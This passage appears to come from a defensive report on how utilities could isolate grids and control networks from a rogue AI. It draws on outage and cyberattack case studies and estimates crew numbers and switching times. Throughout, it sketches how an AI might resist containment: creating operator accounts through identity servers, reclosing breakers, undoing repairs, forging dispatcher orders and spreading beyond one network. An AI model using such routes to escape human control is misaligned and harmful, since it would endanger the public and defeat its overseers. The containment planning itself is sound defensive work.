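If attackers are already inside the network, as this approach assumes, isolating it may not stop them. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move through trusted connections and stolen passwords well before anybody responds, and that isolation is not enough without controls inside the network. Xage sells such controls, but the objection is sound. The malware that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 ran on a timer, so cutting every outside link that evening would not have stopped it. The Australian Signals Directorate says companies must be able to rebuild partly because malicious actions can start after isolation.

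Cutting the links may achieve more against an AI than against ordinary malware. The most capable models need specialised chips that a grid company's control centre is unlikely to own. An AI working from outside would lose contact once the links were cut, and could leave behind only programs small enough to run on the centre's computers. Those programs could still do harm, as the Kyiv malware did, but they would be much less able to adapt to what the staff did next. This would not apply if the company had installed a capable model on site.

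A long isolation also creates risks. The isolated computers miss software updates, and staff carry files in and out on memory sticks, which can be infected. The machine that checks the sticks may be out of date too. A partial remedy is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, so it could send measurements out of the isolated network without letting any command in. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to get expert help with data diodes, because a badly installed one can disrupt operations, for instance by blocking the replies that some programs wait for.

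### Services on the wrong side of the cut

A control network may stop working when it is fully disconnected from other networks because it relies on services that run elsewhere, often on office computers. The Directorate lists many of these services, and staff may not know about them until they are no longer available.

Identity services check passwords. If an operator's workstation relies on a server in the offices for this, it may accept stored passwords for a while after the networks are disconnected, but a colleague called in to help may be unable to log in because their password isn't stored there. Name services translate a computer's name into its numerical address, and address services assign each device its address for a limited time. When the stored names and addresses expire, programs that worked in the first hours can no longer connect to each other.

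Without time services, the clocks in different substations slowly drift apart, and engineers can no longer tell from the logs which breaker opened first. Some protection schemes also need precise time, although many substations get it from satellites and would not be affected. Devices prove their identity to each other with digital certificates, which expire on fixed dates. If the server that renews them is outside the isolated network, connections inside it could fail one after another over the following weeks.

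A SCADA server may keep its files on shared disks in the company's main data centre, in which case it will probably stop as soon as somebody unplugs the cable to them. Backups may be stored there too, along with the settings that engineers need to rebuild a relay.

An AI could also enter the control network through shared services. If it held the identity server at level 1, it could create an operator's account for itself and log in to the control room, reaching level 2 without any special knowledge of industrial equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants companies to build local copies of these services inside the control network. For the same reason, it says backup power, cooling and door locks should be managed from the most critical networks.

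Companies can find these dependencies by testing. The Directorate recommends disconnecting all vital systems together, because a test of only some of them may miss connections among the rest. An afternoon's exercise would reveal the missing disks but probably not the certificates, so passing it is weak evidence that a company could operate disconnected for three months.

### When engineers lose their own network

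Two large accidents show how hard repairs become when engineers depend on the network that has failed. Nobody attacked either company.

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for almost six hours (ThousandEyes, *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*). Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance somebody issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone because a bug in the checking program kept it from blocking the command.

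An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers were designed to withdraw their own routes from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, since this normally means that a server has a bad connection. With the backbone down, they all withdrew their routes at once, so nobody could find them even though they were still running. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, an internet infrastructure organisation, who saw stray name requests rise by 40 per cent worldwide as billions of devices kept requesting Facebook's addresses. Devices in a partly disconnected utility might likewise slow down the remaining network by searching for servers they can no longer reach.

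Facebook had a separate "out-of-band" network for reaching equipment when the main one fails, but it was down too. The loss of name services also broke many of the tools engineers use to diagnose faults. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them at the door. They were delayed again at the machines, because Facebook had chosen routers that are difficult to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considers the extra security worth a slower recovery. A grid company might decide differently, because it may need its own people to take back control of equipment from an intruder.

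After restoring the connection, Facebook brought its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and the company feared that a sudden return could damage electrical systems. It drew on experience from its regular failure drills, though it had never practised losing the entire backbone. Demand returning on this scale could also endanger a small live island of the grid, where an extra 50 megawatts may be enough to pull the frequency down to the emergency threshold within seconds.

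The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a longer outage on 8 July 2022, which cut off more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the Canadian telecoms regulator, traces it to one deleted access list, a filter that limited the routing information a router passed on. Staff removed it at 4:43 in the morning while tidying up the router's settings. The extra routing information overwhelmed the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. The change was part of an upgrade project that Rogers had first rated as high risk, but its risk software lowered the rating to "low" for this step because the earlier steps had gone well.

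Rogers managed its equipment over a network that ran through the same core, so remote engineers could not reach the failed routers. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and most staff had Rogers telephones, which had also stopped working. Employees reached the operations centre after two hours and seven minutes, and Rogers sent other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites after nearly five hours. Without the routers' error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and at first investigated the wrong one.

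For more than an hour, Rogers could not rule out an attack. At 6:00 its chief technology officer warned two competitors, Bell and Telus, about possible cyberattacks. Grid operators facing an AI could be just as unsure, and might spend hours looking for a faulty setting while an intruder worked. Unplugging the network at its boundary does not require a diagnosis, so operators could do that first and investigate afterwards.

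Many Rogers customers could not call the emergency services. The core network had failed, but the radio masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a competitor's network. A line crew with ordinary mobile phones could have the same problem in a partial failure. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams backup phones on other companies' networks.

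Xona Partners also describe a safety feature that could undo a deliberate disconnection. Some routers return to their previous settings if the engineer changing them loses contact before confirming the change. This protects engineers who lock themselves out by mistake. But an engineer who isolates a site remotely may lose contact the same way, and the router would then restore the link. Anyone disconnecting a site by changing router settings should check for this feature first, or have someone at the site unplug the cable.

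In both the Facebook and Rogers accidents, software disconnected the network within minutes, and people needed many hours to reconnect it. A company whose engineers still control the management plane could therefore isolate its systems quickly. If an AI controls the management plane, staff can still unplug cables, but restoring a trustworthy network would probably take longer than it took Facebook or Rogers, because the AI could undo repairs.

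### Shutting down the internet

If an AI had spread to computers around the world, isolating one company would not contain it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined whether the United States could shut down the whole internet at short notice to stop such an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies.

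One option uses the routing system that failed at Facebook. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

Another option is to switch off the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's naming system. Vermeer considers this more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day before failing. An AI could avoid needing name lookups by using numerical addresses.

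People could also disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. A more complete shutdown would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement, and some traffic would still travel over private and satellite links.

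Vermeer concludes that each of these measures could at best contain the AI. People would have to remove it by other means and organise that work without the internet. A shutdown would also do massive economic harm and disrupt the control systems of power grids and other infrastructure that depend on the internet. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to data centres. Those are far smaller tasks, because one grid company can list its own links in advance and knows which of its employees can reach them.

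## Incidents in which staff worked by hand

Staff at several utilities have had to operate equipment by hand after intruders took over or destroyed its digital controls. As far as investigators have established, people rather than AI systems carried out all of these attacks. The cases are still the best guide to how quickly crews can reach switches, pumps and turbines and get them working when the control room is unusable.

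### Ukraine, December 2015

At 15:30 on 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the cursors on control-room screens at a Ukrainian power distribution company and used the company's own software to open circuit breakers. The operators could only watch. According to Whitehead and colleagues, the attack on a second company began a minute later, and a third was attacked at about 16:00. One company supplies the region around Kyiv, and the other two supply Prykarpattia and Chernivtsi in the west. Together they lost more than 130 megawatts of load, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

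The number of substations that lost power is less certain. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for the North American electricity industry, gives a figure of at least 27, and probably more. The true number must be higher than 27, because Kyivoblenergo, the company in the Kyiv region, alone reported 30. Whitehead and colleagues give more than 50, but that is also the number of substations connected to the local dispatch centres that the attackers had entered, so it may include some that lost remote control but not power.

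The attackers also destroyed much of what the companies needed to restore their systems and supply. They overwrote the built-in software of the gateways that passed commands from the control network to substation equipment, so even a control room with clean computers could not have closed the breakers at those substations remotely. They erased workstations and servers, and they had scheduled some of the computers' backup batteries to switch off. One control centre lost its backup power at 18:00, while crews were still restoring supply (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*).

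Thousands of automated calls flooded the telephone lines at the same time. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Kyivoblenergo's call centre was out of action for three hours. E-ISAC thinks the attackers mainly wanted to frustrate customers. Kyivoblenergo said the effect was to slow its response, because its screens were dead and customers could not tell it where the power was out. Crews sent to isolate an area would depend less on customers' calls, because they would already have a list of the switches to open.

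The attack lasted about an hour. At 16:10, staff at one company first tried to stop it by disabling the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers carried on with a second one. The staff then shut down the whole SCADA system and, finally, the encrypted connection that let the attackers in. One company disabled remote access in time to save only one substation. The incident supports the Australian Signals Directorate's low opinion of administrative controls, and it suggests that operators who wait to see whether a mild measure works may lose most of their substations.

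Field staff then went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that restoration took three to six hours, depending on the place. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all 80,000 of its affected customers by 18:56, just under three and a half hours after the first breaker opened.

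Conditions were favourable. Sobczak and Behr report temperatures above 10 °C in much of the country that day, compared with a December average of about −2 °C in Kyiv. Two of the three areas were mostly rural, people there were used to power cuts, and hospitals commonly kept backup generators. According to E&E News, the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, and the crews knew where the breakers were. Lee and Conway, who helped to investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the six-hour recovery is often mistaken for a success of cyber defence. They credit operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand.

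The control systems took far longer to recover than the power supply. In February 2016, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* said all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory says that more than two months after the attack, staff were working the substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely. Lee and Conway say the companies were without automation for almost a year. Keeping people within reach of dozens of substations for that long takes far more staff time than sending them out for one evening. The companies also had to worry about what else the attackers had left behind. Michael Assante, a director of the training firm SANS Institute and co-author of E-ISAC's analysis, asked in E&E News how a utility would bring back substations and devices that it no longer trusted.

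The crews closed breakers that the attackers had opened, so the case tests restoration more directly than isolation. For either job, crews have to travel to the site, find the right breaker and do much the same work at the panel. Closing a breaker requires more checks than opening one, so the crews might have finished sooner if they had only had to open them.

Isolation is also harder because the breakers have to stay open even if the opponent wants them closed. The Ukrainian crews had less trouble keeping breakers in the position they set. The attackers had cut their own route to some breakers by ruining the converters in front of them, and the operators had shut down SCADA, so the attackers could not remotely reopen those breakers once a crew had closed them. An AI that wanted to keep control of a grid would have good reason to leave the converters working.

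### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) explains that the state counted every system in which investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply was affected. Fewer communities, therefore, probably had to do anything by hand. *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (Security Today, 2026) names five that did.

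Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, had the most serious interruption. The attackers shut down the controls of its well and treatment plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less while staff looked for the cause. Workers then took manual control of the pump and had the plant running again in less than two hours, without first having to repair the automatic controls (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*).

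The Hacker News (2026) reports that Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, lost cellular communications with two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage to higher ground. Crews ran the system manually, and neither water levels nor water quality suffered. The city restored communications by the afternoon of Tuesday 28 July, a day or two after the attack. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service after losing automated controls, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support the work.

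The attacks reached beyond Minnesota, and the FBI confirmed similar ones on water and wastewater facilities in at least seven states. McLaughlin also lists a pump station near Atlanta that failed at night, after which officials briefly told residents to boil their water. Several experts suspected Iran, but by mid-August the US government had not named a culprit. The attackers seem to have picked easy targets, such as devices that were open to the internet or still had factory passwords.

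Some operators had avoided the problem by never connecting their equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately left such technology out of his wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much money, time and expertise. His staff routinely run the plant without remote control.

Workers have much more time to correct a problem in a water system than in a power grid. Braham's tower held enough water to give workers time to find the fault, and a person can watch a tank's level and start or stop a pump as needed. A live electrical island, a section of the grid running on its own, has no comparable store unless it has large batteries or a similar reserve, so it can fail within seconds. The Minnesota cases therefore provide little evidence that people could balance such an island by hand.

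These incidents are more useful as evidence about cutting data links. Plymouth's towers and lift stations lost their connection to the control room, much as they would if the city had cut it on purpose, and crews kept the service going. The Australian Signals Directorate wants services to keep running in isolation for three months, but Plymouth's crews did this for only a day or two at a handful of sites.

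### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged the remote terminal units (RTUs) at about 30 substations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. The distribution companies that supervise the farms lost their link to the sites and could no longer see or operate the substation equipment. These substations normally have no staff on site. The farms kept generating, because losing an RTU does not open a breaker.

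The attack also shows that an intruder does not have to take over the levels of control in order. The attackers controlled substation devices, as at level 3, but not the distribution companies' control centres. If one of those companies had wanted to disconnect a farm that day, it could presumably have used its working control room to open a breaker at its own end of the line.

CERT Polska found that some of the farms' RTUs restarted endlessly after the attackers loaded corrupted software, while others had lost all their files. The attackers also set new passwords and unreachable network addresses on the devices that connect older equipment to the network. Engineers cannot repair an unreachable device remotely, so somebody has to visit it. The attack came during low temperatures and snowstorms, which would have made travel to unstaffed sites slower than it was in Ukraine.

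Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a serious failure. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant that the attackers also entered, where security software blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data.

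CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack the same morning on a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7:00 the plant lost its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. The attackers had stopped the controllers for both and set a password to prevent staff from restarting them. They also reset ten network devices and gave them unreachable addresses.

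The staff began recovery work at about 7:30. They returned the controllers to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The interruption was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff worked on site, but they restored the digital controls rather than running the turbine by hand. They could do this quickly because they had usable backups. A protection engineer could restore an altered relay in a similar way if the AI had not reached the backup file and the relay's own software was still sound.

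The staff did not know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, and the company assumed one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event to the authorities only for information, and CERT Polska then took more than three months to work out how the intruders got in. The wrong diagnosis did not delay the restart, but it meant the staff rebuilt the controllers while the intruders were still connected.

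The attackers were active in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began. CERT Polska describes no second attempt to stop the turbine, but returning the controllers to factory settings erased their logs, so an unsuccessful attempt might have left little trace. Before they left, the attackers opened a SCADA page, probably to see what they had achieved. They then damaged the controller they had used to get in so badly that neither the plant's staff nor a forensic laboratory could revive it.

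That controller had a connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. The distribution company used a private mobile network to communicate with the sites on its grid, and a faulty configuration let any device on the network contact any other. The attackers went from a wind farm through the mobile network to the controller, which still had its factory password. Once inside, they also tried to log in to the firewall, but failed. Unplugging the plant from the internet would have left the intruders' connection in place. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere, so a crew isolating a site should look for a mobile modem as well as cables.

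### Sites, distance, staff and equipment

| Case | Sites | Distance | People | Equipment | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least 30 substations, perhaps more than 50 | Three regions, each with its own company | Field crews used to manual work | Remote control added to substations with Soviet-era manual controls | 3 to 6 hours |
| Braham, 2026 | One well and treatment plant | One small town | Town water workers | A pump that could run under manual control | Less than 2 hours |
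| Plymouth, 2026 | Two towers and several lift stations | One city | City crews | Sites linked by the cellular network | No interruption |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | About 30 substations | Scattered sites | Normally nobody on site | Digital controllers, many with factory passwords | No interruption |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | One plant | Staff already there | Plant operators | Digital controllers with backups | A short outage |

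Restoration time rose with the number of sites, but much more slowly. When malware blacked out a single substation near Kyiv in 2016, everyone had power again within 75 minutes. Kyivoblenergo had 30 substations to restore in 2015 and took less than three times as long. Crews can work in parallel, so with enough of them the total time depends mostly on the longest journey, but with too few, each crew has to drive from one substation to the next, which takes longer. Neither E-ISAC nor CISA reports how many crews went out in Ukraine, so it is hard to apply the six hours to another company.

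Distance is likely to matter more outside Ukraine. Marty Edwards, then head of the US government's industrial cyber response team, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. The SANS Institute warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand, as the Ukrainian utilities did.

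The age of the equipment probably matters less for isolating part of a grid than for running it by hand afterwards. Modern high-voltage breakers usually have a hand lever too, so a crew can open a line at a new substation as well as at an old one. Old controls help more when staff have to keep a district supplied for weeks using panel meters and telephone calls. Experience helps with both jobs. Crews who operate breakers by hand every month will find and open them faster than crews who have only read the procedure, even with worse equipment.

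In these incidents, the attackers left the breakers, the pump and the turbine in working order, so staff needed only to regain control of them. An AI might not leave the equipment intact. In Ukraine, the crews could also reach the substations and find out where to go, despite jammed phone lines and failing backup power. If they had also lost their radios and mobile phones, someone would have had to deliver their orders in person.

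None of these cases involved an opponent that kept adapting across all the sites while crews worked. In Ukraine, the attackers adapted by switching to a second account, but their active attack ended after about an hour. The later loss of backup power came from a timer they had set beforehand. In Minnesota, the attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and exposed devices. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant were present during the recovery, but only at that site, and they made mistakes, such as failing to reach some motor drives because they tried the wrong network port.

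Human attackers are also limited by their numbers. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work, and that the 2016 malware, which followed a fixed script, could do the same in 45 seconds. An AI running many copies of itself could combine the malware's speed with human attackers' ability to adapt, with one copy watching each substation and closing a breaker again as soon as the crew drove away. In its account of the 2015 attack, CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Against such an AI, a crew would have to disable the remote control and lock a disconnector before leaving each site. The three to six hours in Ukraine do not include that work.

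## How many crews and how many hours

The most detailed account of how crews would work without control-room computers is a 2017 study by staff of FERC (the US energy regulator) and NERC. It covers restoring power after a blackout rather than isolating an area, but both jobs involve calling people out, driving to substations and switching by hand. The study therefore helps estimate how long isolation would take and how many people it would need.

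### Eight organisations without SCADA

In January 2016 FERC published a review of nine organisations' restoration plans. The review recommended a further study of what would happen if SCADA or the EMS failed during a blackout, as SCADA had in Ukraine a month earlier. Eight organisations with major responsibilities for the grid volunteered for that study. The study team read their plans, visited them, and asked how they would cope with failures ranging from some RTUs to all of SCADA.

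All eight said they could still restore the grid, but more slowly and with more staff. They thought full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day even with working computers. The study gives no estimate of the extra time.

These answers may be optimistic. The team sought participants with a reputation for competence and experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, so an average utility might do worse. It relied on documents and discussions and did not time crews in the field. Most participants had not included the loss of SCADA in their restoration training. The study also assumed that the computers had simply stopped working, whereas an AI in the control centre could reclose breakers that crews had opened.

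During a blackout, crews work with dead lines, but traffic lights are out and substation batteries are running down. On a live grid they don't have those two problems, but the breakers carry current, and opening tie lines in the wrong order can overload the ones that remain.

### Where the crews would go

The participants did not expect to need people at every substation. One participant's plan divides its substations into three groups. Skilled staff would occupy the "base" substations around the clock and drive fixed routes from there to inspect the "route" substations. They would visit the rest, called "non-route" substations, only for a specific reason, such as storm damage.

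Some participants had already chosen the substations that staff would go to first. Their lists include the substations where tie lines connect to neighbouring grids, and crews would have to reach those same substations to isolate the area. A utility with such a list has done part of the planning for isolation, even if it made the list for another purpose.

To call people out, some participants keep lists of named staff with their skills and the places that may need them. Others list only the qualified people in each district, because holidays and illness kept making more exact lists wrong. All said that assigned staff live near the substations where they work. One participant's field staff always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles, while others keep printed diagrams and instructions at the substations.

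Once switching at a substation is finished, some participants send in people who only read meters and report, so that the skilled staff can move to the next site. The meter readers may come from line maintenance or construction. Field staff usually work 12-hour shifts, and at most 16 hours in an emergency. Substations often have one or two beds but generally lack enough food, water and toilets for a long stay, so somebody has to organise those.

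The control room also needs more people. Dispatchers give orders by voice, and staff track progress by marking printed diagrams of the grid. Some participants appoint "pinners", who use coloured pins to show which lines are live. Another person may only sort readings from the field. Substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables at hand.

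Not all of these methods would work against an AI. Some participants have technicians read voltages from digital relays, which could show false values at level 3. Most use a spreadsheet to track generation and load in each island, and an AI at level 1 could alter a spreadsheet on an office computer. FERC suggests keeping a laminated paper version in case no computers are available.

More recent exercises have been larger but less specific. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, a North American exercise with both cyber and physical threats, in November 2025. That was 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. In GridEx, many organisations test their emergency plans at the same time, which is a good way to find coordination problems. NERC released its lessons from the exercise in March 2026, and the association mentions no timed manual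 switching in its notice about them.

### An estimate for the boundary

Crews do not have to visit every substation to isolate an area. They have to open each line that crosses its boundary, at one end at least. An area with 300 substations might have only 20 on its boundary. A simple formula gives a rough time for the work:

T = t0 + ceil(N/C) × (d + s)

T is the number of hours until the crews have finished at every site. The call-out time, t0, covers reaching the crews, briefing them and getting them into their vehicles. N is the number of sites and C is the number of crews. Each site takes d hours of travel and s hours of switching and locking. "Ceil" means rounding up to a whole number, because a crew cannot visit a fraction of a site.

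Suppose call-out takes an hour, each journey 45 minutes and the work at each site half an hour. These are assumptions, since none of the published studies measures these times. With 20 crews for 20 sites, each crew makes one visit, so the job takes 1 + (1 × 1.25) = 2.25 hours.

| Sites | Crews | Visits per crew, at most | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |
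| 20 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 60 | 5 | 7.25 |
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 19.75 |

The choice of boundary matters more than anything else in the table. Twenty crews can cut off the area in a little over two hours, but they would need almost 20 hours to visit all of its substations. That exceeds the 16-hour shift limit, so a second set of crews would have to take over.

Adding crews shortens the work only when it reduces the largest number of sites any one crew must visit. For 20 sites, 19 crews take as long as ten, because in both cases at least one crew has to go to a second site. A utility that is one or two crews short of such a reduction could save over an hour by borrowing them from a neighbour.

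The formula treats all journeys as equal, but the last crew to finish determines the total. If 19 of the 20 crews drive for less than 45 minutes and the last one drives for two hours, the boundary is not fully open until 3.5 hours after the start. Planners should therefore use the longest journey when each crew has one site, and an average only when crews make many visits.

In half an hour at a site, an experienced crew can check the breaker, open it, open and lock the disconnector, and report, but that leaves little time to deal with a fault. Locking the far end of each line as well doubles the number of sites, although the company on the other side may be able to send its own crews.

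Crews may also have to wait for each other. Opening all the tie lines on one signal avoids overloading the last few, but it requires a crew at each line. Ten crews at a 20-line boundary would have to open the lines in stages, and between stages somebody would have to reduce the power transfer across the boundary. The table does not include the time these reductions take. If each one took an hour because staff had to telephone power plants or disconnect customers, reducing the transfer would take longer than the switching.

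### Comparison with real switching

In Ukraine in 2015, Kyivoblenergo had restored power at 30 substations just under 3.5 hours after the attack began. With the assumed values, the formula gives 4.75 hours for 10 to 14 crews, 3.5 hours for 15 to 29, and 2.25 hours for 30. Since the real number of crews is unknown, the agreement shows only that the assumptions are reasonable.

The formula gives 2.25 hours for a single substation, but Ukrenergo needed only 75 minutes after the 2016 Kyiv attack, probably because its staff were at the substation or close by. Having people already on site removes most of the call-out and travel time, which is a good reason to place crews at the boundary as soon as operators suspect an intrusion.

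Johannesburg's electricity company, City Power, has repeatedly had to switch by hand for load shedding, in which South African utilities cut off one district after another for a few hours each when the country is short of generation. The news site Daily Investor reported that about 60 per cent of the city's substations still needed manual switching.

City Power reportedly lacked enough operators to work its network by hand during load shedding. In several suburbs the power did not return after the scheduled cut, and residents waited one to three hours for somebody to restore it. TechCentral reported that the company had just under 800 open work orders and 60 repair teams on 9 June 2021. The next morning it had more than 1,100 orders and fewer than 50 teams, including contractors.

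A year later, city councillor Nicolene Jonker told residents that half the operators were busy switching districts on and off every two hours. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that City Power's spokesman agreed with her. Substations also kept tripping when power returned, because so much equipment started at once.

City Power's repair rate gives another rough check on the formula's 1.25 hours per site. An official said in the Daily Investor article that City Power could deal with about 800 faults a day out of the 4,000 that residents reported. If it had 50 teams at the time, each handled 16 faults a day. That is one every 1.5 hours if the teams worked around the clock in shifts, or one every 0.75 hours if each worked only 12 hours. The formula's figure lies between the two. But the number of teams comes from a different report, and repairing a fault is not the same work as opening a breaker.

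Johannesburg's trouble came mostly from having to repeat the work and from closing switches, whereas a crew isolating an area opens each switch once and locks it. But if an AI could keep reclosing breakers, crews would have to return to the same substations every few hours until they were exhausted, much as City Power's operators did.

### How many people can do the work

The United States had 24,790 workers who repaired electrical equipment in power stations, substations and relays in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Electric power companies employed 14,360 of them. Another 4,480 worked for local governments, some of which run their own utilities.

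Line workers, who build and repair power lines, are a separate and much larger group. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* list 120,170 of them at the same date. WageDex's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Salary*, a page that republishes the bureau's data, gives 131,070 for May 2025.

Neither figure is a count of the people authorized to switch high-voltage equipment. Each utility authorizes its own switching staff, usually after training and a test. Their number could be higher or lower than the number of substation repairers, because some repairers work only inside power stations and never switch a line, while some line workers do switch at substations. It is almost certainly far below the number of line workers, so adding the two groups would badly overstate how many crews are available.

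The repairers are also unevenly spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,790 in the New York metropolitan area but only 160 in all of Minnesota and 110 in Oregon. If a crew is two people, opening a 20-site boundary with 20 crews takes 40 people, or a quarter of Minnesota's repairers. Sixty crews would take three quarters of them, but some repairers would be unavailable because they were asleep, on holiday or several hours' drive away.

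The equipment is harder to count. The US government restricts access to HIFLD's *Electric Substations*, its data on substation locations. American press reports have for years used a round figure of about 55,000 transmission substations, which gives only a sense of scale.

A national count of tie lines would be less useful, because the lines that matter depend on the area people want to isolate. Neighbouring grid companies know which lines run between them, since they meter the power on each. But if people want to cut off one city, many of the lines that cross its boundary may belong to a single company and not appear on any list of tie lines. Someone has to draw that boundary on a map and count the lines that cross it to get N for the formula.

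### Guarding the sites afterwards

A crew that cannot lock out remote control would have to leave people behind to watch the breaker. A utility with 300 substations would need 1,200 people a day to keep two people at each one in 12-hour shifts. If each person worked four days a week, the utility would need a staff of 2,100, which is more than the number of substation repairers in any state except New York and Texas.

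On the same rota, all 14,360 repairers who work for US power companies could guard about 2,050 substations. That is less than 4 per cent of the 55,000 substations, and nobody would be left for repairs. A whole country therefore could not keep permanent guards at every substation, and neither could most single utilities.

Guarding only the boundary is much easier. Twenty sites need 80 guards a day, or 140 in total to allow for days off. They need hardly any guards if the crews have locked the disconnectors open and uncoupled the motors. The locking takes an extra 20 minutes at each site and can save weeks of guard duty.

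The second person at each site does not have to be a switching expert. Participants in the 2017 study planned to have line maintenance and construction staff read meters, and the NERC task force report *Severe Impact Resilience* (2012) suggests using security guards for some of this work. In an emergency, one qualified person and one helper would probably be enough to guard a site, which would halve the number of qualified people needed. The helper should know how to recognise that a breaker has closed and whom to tell, but should not touch the breaker.

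Someone also has to collect the reports. If 300 sites each call in once an hour and each call takes two minutes, ten people would have to be on the telephone all the time. NERC recommends giving each site a fixed time to report and a standard format, so that calls do not pile up and staff notice when one is missing.

Staff might have to stay for a long time. Participants in FERC's study said that after a cyberattack they might keep restored islands separate until they knew the cause was gone, to avoid a second wide blackout. This is sensible, but each island needs its own staff to balance supply and demand. They would monitor the frequency by talking to the power plants, which control it with their own equipment. If an attack had disabled the controls of the generator setting the frequency, they would switch to another generator.

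Unplugging the control centre and its backup from the substations would reduce the need for guards faster than anything else. This is harder because utilities keep backup links, which may run over fibre, telephone lines and microwave. FERC also recommends considering RTUs that switch to the mobile network when their normal connection fails. That is useful after a storm, but here it could restore a link that staff had just unplugged, so they would have to disconnect the mobile connection at the control centre too.

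Moving to the backup control centre may not help. NERC warned that an attacker could compromise both centres through the connection that keeps their data identical. Its task force suggested that companies consider not synchronising the centres when the threat is high.

### How an AI could slow the crews

An AI that also held staff communications, maps or door locks could slow each part of the job. The table shows the effect of changing the formula's inputs one at a time, then all together. The sizes of the changes are again assumptions, chosen to show which inputs matter most.

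| Problem | Changed input | 20 sites, 20 crews | 300 sites, 60 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.25 h | 7.25 h |
| Telephones fail and messengers fetch the crews | Call-out takes 3.5 hours | 4.75 h | 9.75 h |
| Forged orders send a quarter of the crews elsewhere | 15 or 45 crews remain | 3.5 h | 9.75 h |
| Traffic doubles every journey | Travel takes 1.5 hours | 3 h | 11 h |
| Electronic locks delay entry | Work at each site takes 45 minutes | 2.5 h | 8.5 h |
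| Poor maps make crews check half as many sites again | 30 or 450 sites | 3.5 h | 11 h |
| All of these | All of the above | 8 h | 26 h |

Despite these problems, the crews could open a 20-site boundary within one shift, but visiting all 300 substations would take more than a day. A delay in calling people out adds the same few hours in both cases, whereas a delay in travel or at the site recurs on every visit. Even small obstacles at each site are therefore worth removing when crews have many sites to visit.

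#### Forged orders

An AI could imitate a dispatcher's voice, especially if it had recordings of the control room's calls. NERC proposed a "challenge and password" for orders, a question and answer that only certain people know. If the utility sent the passwords by e-mail, an AI at level 1 might have them. It would be safer for a supervisor to hand them out on paper and change them each shift.

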